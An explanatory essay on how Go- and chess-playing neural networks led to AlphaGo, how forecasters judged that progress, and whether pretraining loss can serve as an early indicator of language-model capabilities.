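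AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned without any human games. It played against itself using search, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search selected. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives this network a rating of 3,055 Elo when it played without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search, was rated 3,144, so the network alone would have won about 37% of games against it. AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 5,185.

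Silver and colleagues also used human games to train a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, beat the human-trained player after less than 24 hours of training. A network can therefore be more useful for playing Go even if it is worse at predicting human moves. Both players used search, however, so the result does not show how the two networks would have compared without it.

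KataGo, a later program that also learned by playing against itself, played at the level of a weak professional without search, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Searching only eight positions per move added about 325 Elo points, enough to place it among the world's top 500 players.

Reading ahead also seems to help predict the moves of very strong players. *Matilda* (2026) compared move predictors with and without information from a KataGo search. The search made almost no difference for amateur games on KGS but clearly improved predictions of professional moves. This may partly explain why the networks of 2014 could predict KGS moves so well without any search.

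### Chess networks and look-ahead inside the network

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to chess with a much larger network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one learned from the evaluations of a stronger program that uses search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the network's rating in fast games on the chess site Lichess as 2895 and calls this grandmaster level.

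Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) are more cautious in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, noting that the 2895 rating came from games against humans and that the same program rated 2299 in a tournament against chess engines. They also describe the program as comparing the values of the positions one move ahead, which is slightly more than the Go networks of 2014 did.

A network may work out future moves internally even when the program using it does not search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position and has to choose the knight move.

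The researchers altered each puzzle slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both versions, then replaced its internal numbers for one square in the original with those from the altered version. If this greatly reduced the probability that the network gave to the right move, the original numbers for that square must have held information it needed.

The square of White's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Changing the network's internal numbers for that square in one middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. A simple program that Jenner and colleagues trained on the network's internal numbers also identified White's second move with 92% accuracy.

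This is strong evidence of look-ahead in some positions, but the researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. The results also do not show that the Go networks of 2014 looked ahead internally, since those were much smaller and of a different type.

Later work found that the look-ahead in Leela's network goes further but is unreliable. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. In some puzzles, the middle layers find the winning move and the last layers replace it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on such puzzles and concludes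 that learned preferences override the look-ahead.

Miłosz and colleagues worked with Leela's newest chess network, which they consider the strongest that plays without search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes its design. They identified the problem Clark and Storkey had worried about in 2014. The network had learned from games played with search, so when it plays without search it reaches positions that differ from those in its training games. They trained it further on games against itself without search, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Another copy, which they trained further only on puzzles, improved the most at solving them but became about 260 Elo points weaker at chess.

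## From the networks to AlphaGo, and what forecasters made of them

In early 2014 the best Go programs still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional. For *The Mystery of Go* (Wired, 2014), Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, whose Crazy Stone was one of those programs, when a program would win without a handicap. Coulom replied, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

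Levinovitz suspected that even ten years was too optimistic. He recalled that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given much the same answer in 2007. Hsu had also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much in a program able to beat the best players. His date, about 2017, was close, but he was wrong about the method. When a blog reprinted part of the article, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go. He did not expect them to match the best programs, but thought it would be interesting to see where they failed.

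### Reactions in December 2014

On 15 December 2014, MIT Technology Review reported on the Edinburgh network and said that human mastery of Go was "about to fall to the relentless onslaught of machine learning algorithms". The American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) repeated the line to players. The economist Arnold Kling discussed the Technology Review article in *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, and his readers objected that the network was weaker than the best existing programs, which were weaker than professionals. They were right about the network's strength. The magazine's prediction later came true, but it gave no date, and a network that lost to Fuego in seven games out of eight was weak evidence for it.

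Erik Bernhardsson, a programmer who had been training networks to play chess, made a more specific forecast in *Deep learning for… Go*. He offered to bet "a couple of hundred bucks" that adding search to Clark and Storkey's network would produce the best Go program in the world. He thought the main change needed was turning the move predictor into an evaluation function.

Members of the Computer-go mailing list, who knew the most about Go programs, disagreed about how much the networks would help. Hiroshi Yamashita thought that combining the larger network with search and better rollouts would produce a contender for the strongest program. Hideki Kato replied that better knowledge of moves helps a search only a little. In his view, a Monte Carlo program's strength depends mainly on whether its rollouts correctly show which groups live and die. He cited a game in which three groups were safe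 but sometimes died in the rollouts. Near the end of that game, three programs estimated Black's chances of winning at 50%, 60% and 70%.

In January 2015 Jonas Kahn suggested getting round bad rollouts by training a network to predict who would win from a given position. Stefan Kaitschick objected that the core lesson of Monte Carlo tree search was to keep one's hands off "that evaluation button". Detlef Schmicker had already pointed out that training data is much harder to get for an evaluation function than for move prediction.

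### What the first combination with search implied

Maddison and colleagues had already built a program that combined their network with search. The network was too slow to run on every position in the tree, so the program collected new positions in batches of 128 and sent each batch to a graphics card. The search continued until the network's probabilities came back about 0.15 seconds later, and the program then used them to steer later descents towards the moves the network gave higher probabilities.

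They tested this program only against the network playing without search. But the network alone had also played Pachi, so the Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how the combined program would have done against Pachi:

| Rollouts per move | Combined program against network alone | Network alone against Pachi | Implied lead over Pachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67.6% (+128 Elo) | 47.4% (−18 Elo) | +110 Elo |
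| 100,000 | 86.7% (+326 Elo) | 11.0% (−363 Elo) | −37 Elo |

At 100,000 rollouts the sampling error is about 65 points, so the combined program was roughly equal to Pachi. Pachi ranked 2 dan on KGS, far below a professional. In ratings DeepMind published later, Pachi with a larger search was 1,610 points below Fan Hui, the European champion, so it would win about one game in 10,000 against him.

The estimate may overstate the combined program's strength. Elo differences do not always add up across three players, and a program that searches with a network's help may do unusually well against that network because it can find the blunders the network makes. On the other hand, the program was far from fully developed. Its rollouts were very simple, and during each 0.15-second wait for the network, the search ran about 7,000 of them without the network's latest predictions. It ran on a machine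 with one graphics card, where 100,000 rollouts took only about two seconds at 47,000 per second.

A careful reader in December 2014 could have concluded that combining convolutional networks with tree search was promising and had obvious room to improve, but not that it would beat a professional within ten months. Maddison and colleagues predicted only "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible" as computers improved, and gave no date.

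### What AlphaGo added

All four of them worked on AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, a paper with twenty authors. Move prediction was the part that changed least. AlphaGo's move predictor, called the policy network, reached 57.0% accuracy at best, compared with 55.2% for the 2014 network. It did so by averaging its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. That was so slow in a search that AlphaGo with the averaged version won only 5% of games against AlphaGo with its usual network. The usual network took 5 milliseconds and was 55.4% accurate, almost the same as the 2014 network.

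In Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that the policy network predicted 57% of human moves and that the previous record was 44%. Hassabis (2016) gave the same comparison in a second post, also titled *AlphaGo*. The 44% was Clark and Storkey's result, which the scientific paper accurately describes as the best "from other research groups". The announcements left out that qualification and the 55% that DeepMind's own researchers had published thirteen months earlier, so most of the apparent jump in accuracy was not new.

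The team made larger changes in how it used the policy network. It first made a copy and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training program made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for the 2014 network, a gain of more than 660 Elo points.

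Even the original policy network, trained only on human games, won 55% of its games against Pachi set to 400,000 rollouts. Its accuracy was nearly the same as the 2014 network's, so its stronger play is puzzling. It had more filters and some new inputs, including one that ruled out filling in the player's own eyes. That input may have prevented some disastrous moves without affecting accuracy much.

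The team also trained a value network to predict the winner, as Kahn had suggested. Schmicker had been right to worry about data. When the team trained the network on positions from complete human games, it memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.37 on new positions but 0.19 on the training positions. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result, so they contain much less information than the same number of positions from different games. The researchers solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training positions.

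AlphaGo used both networks in its search. At each position in the tree, it chose the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average result of the search so far after that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tried moves with a high P early, but kept exploring them only if the results were good. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. For P, it used the original policy network, since the improved copy made the search weaker. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because human players suggest a wider range of promising moves.

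They then rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, at five seconds per move:

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

The versions of AlphaGo with no policy network used a simple pattern-based predictor instead. On the same scale, Crazy Stone had 1929 points and Fan Hui 2908.

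These ratings largely settle the argument on the mailing list. Kato was wrong that better move knowledge helps only a little, since replacing the pattern predictor with the policy network raised the rating of a rollout-based search from 1457 to 2416. The value network added another 474 points, so he was right that poor judgement of positions was holding programs back. Bernhardsson would probably have won his bet, at least with the larger network. The version with a policy network and rollouts, the same two components as in December 2014, was nearly 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, though it would still have lost to Fan Hui about 17 times out of 18.

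### The matches

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in London from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. It also won three of five informal games, which were played with less thinking time. The gap between the networks and this first win over a professional was less than ten months, but it looked like thirteen to outsiders because DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016.

In early February, Hassabis announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, for a million dollars in Seoul from 9 to 15 March (Society of Actuaries, 2016). AlphaGo won 4–1 (Taylor, 2016, *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*).

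### The dispute over surprise

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", and cited three works in support. Two dated from 2000 and 2002, and a forecast of ten years or more from either date would be consistent with a win in 2015. The third was the Wired article, in which Coulom had said "maybe ten years", not "at least" ten. So the claim rests mainly on one expert's hesitant but well-informed guess.

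Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, accepted the claim. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that AlphaGo had arrived at least a decade ahead of the trend. He had previously said in private that a sharp jump in Go ability by a neural network would be a warning sign. He argued that if fairly simple algorithms could learn what human masters know by intuition, then human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed. He also thought the result disproved the idea that AI always improves smoothly. He later admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

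The philosopher Nick Bostrom called AlphaGo's technology "very much continuous" with recent work, in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, but Maddison and colleagues had described such a hybrid in 2014.

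Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made the most detailed case that AlphaGo's success should not have been a surprise. He pointed out that Coulom's view was not the consensus. A year before the announcement, Michael Bowling, who had led the work on a nearly unbeatable poker program, had told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' ranks and projected superhuman play in about four years. Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks. By January 2016, Facebook's Darkforest had reached 5 dan on KGS, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan.

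Brundage also argued that any fair comparison has to allow for DeepMind's larger team and much larger computers. AlphaGo's rating depends on hardware. With two seconds per move and 48 processors, it was 2181 with one graphics card and 2890 with eight. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards, and had a rating of 3140, so the cluster accounts for only the last 250 points. Even with a single graphics card, AlphaGo was about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had 32 processors and more time per move. Better hardware and better methods each explain a good deal of the jump.

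The forecasts are harder to evaluate. Yamashita's is impressive because he made it years in advance, but progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage conceded that anyone repeating the exercise in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Hindsight is also a problem, because after a surprising event a search through old blog posts and conversations will usually find someone who expected it, while few people look for equally confident forecasts of events that never happened. Some people later said that anyone who followed the research closely could have seen AlphaGo coming, but this can't be checked without dated probabilities.

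In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI would advance in sudden jumps. Christiano expected mostly steady progress in anything valuable, because many people would already be working on it and would take the small steps first. On this view, AI could improve suddenly at Go because few people had invested much in it before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky objected that it is easy to draw a smooth curve afterwards, when you know which quantity to plot. Since both views could explain AlphaGo, they looked for a future event they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

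### Forecasts with a record

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought it unlikely. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also thought it unlikely. AI specialists gave it a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

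This tournament is better evidence than the recollections about Go, because the organisers wrote down all the questions beforehand and scored the failures along with the successes. Across the olympiad and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. The same forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across the 38 questions resolved by then, simply extending the current trend gave better forecasts than individual forecasters did, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

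An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the statistician Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, and only the experts had improved by the second year.

Surveys of AI researchers give a less consistent picture. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared two surveys with later events. Of the milestones he could judge from the 2016 survey, six came earlier than the typical expert expected and six later. In the 2022 survey, nine came earlier and none later, and some of them had already happened when the researchers answered. Alexander suspected that people tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. Such an answer looks like foresight when progress happens to match it, and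 Coulom's forecast of ten years may have been one.

Brundage tested his preference for trends by publishing forecasts for 2017 and scoring them in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. His Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. He did best where he could extend an existing trend. For example, he gave an 80% chance that the best program's median score on a set of Atari games would be 300–500% of a human tester's, and a program reached 434%. But that program used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best program he knew of with resources comparable to theirs reached only 223%. As with AlphaGo, how good the forecast looks depends on whether one allows for hardware.

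### Loss as an early indicator

Language models have a close counterpart to prediction accuracy in their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions much as the Go networks learned to predict the next move. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this loss to track progress and agree on safety measures (Pachocki, 2026).

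According to OpenAI's figures, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast names a measurable level in advance, which nobody did for Go in 2014, although "transformative" leaves some room for argument.

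Predicting when that level will be reached is harder. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. A forecaster who extended the older trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong about the date, even with the right measure and accurate data.

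Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In an extreme example from Go, the accuracy of the network DeepMind used in its search rose by 0.2 percentage points between December 2014 and October 2015, while the program went from about Pachi's level to beating a professional.

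Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect for language models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher on a broad index of abilities. Scores at a given loss rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.
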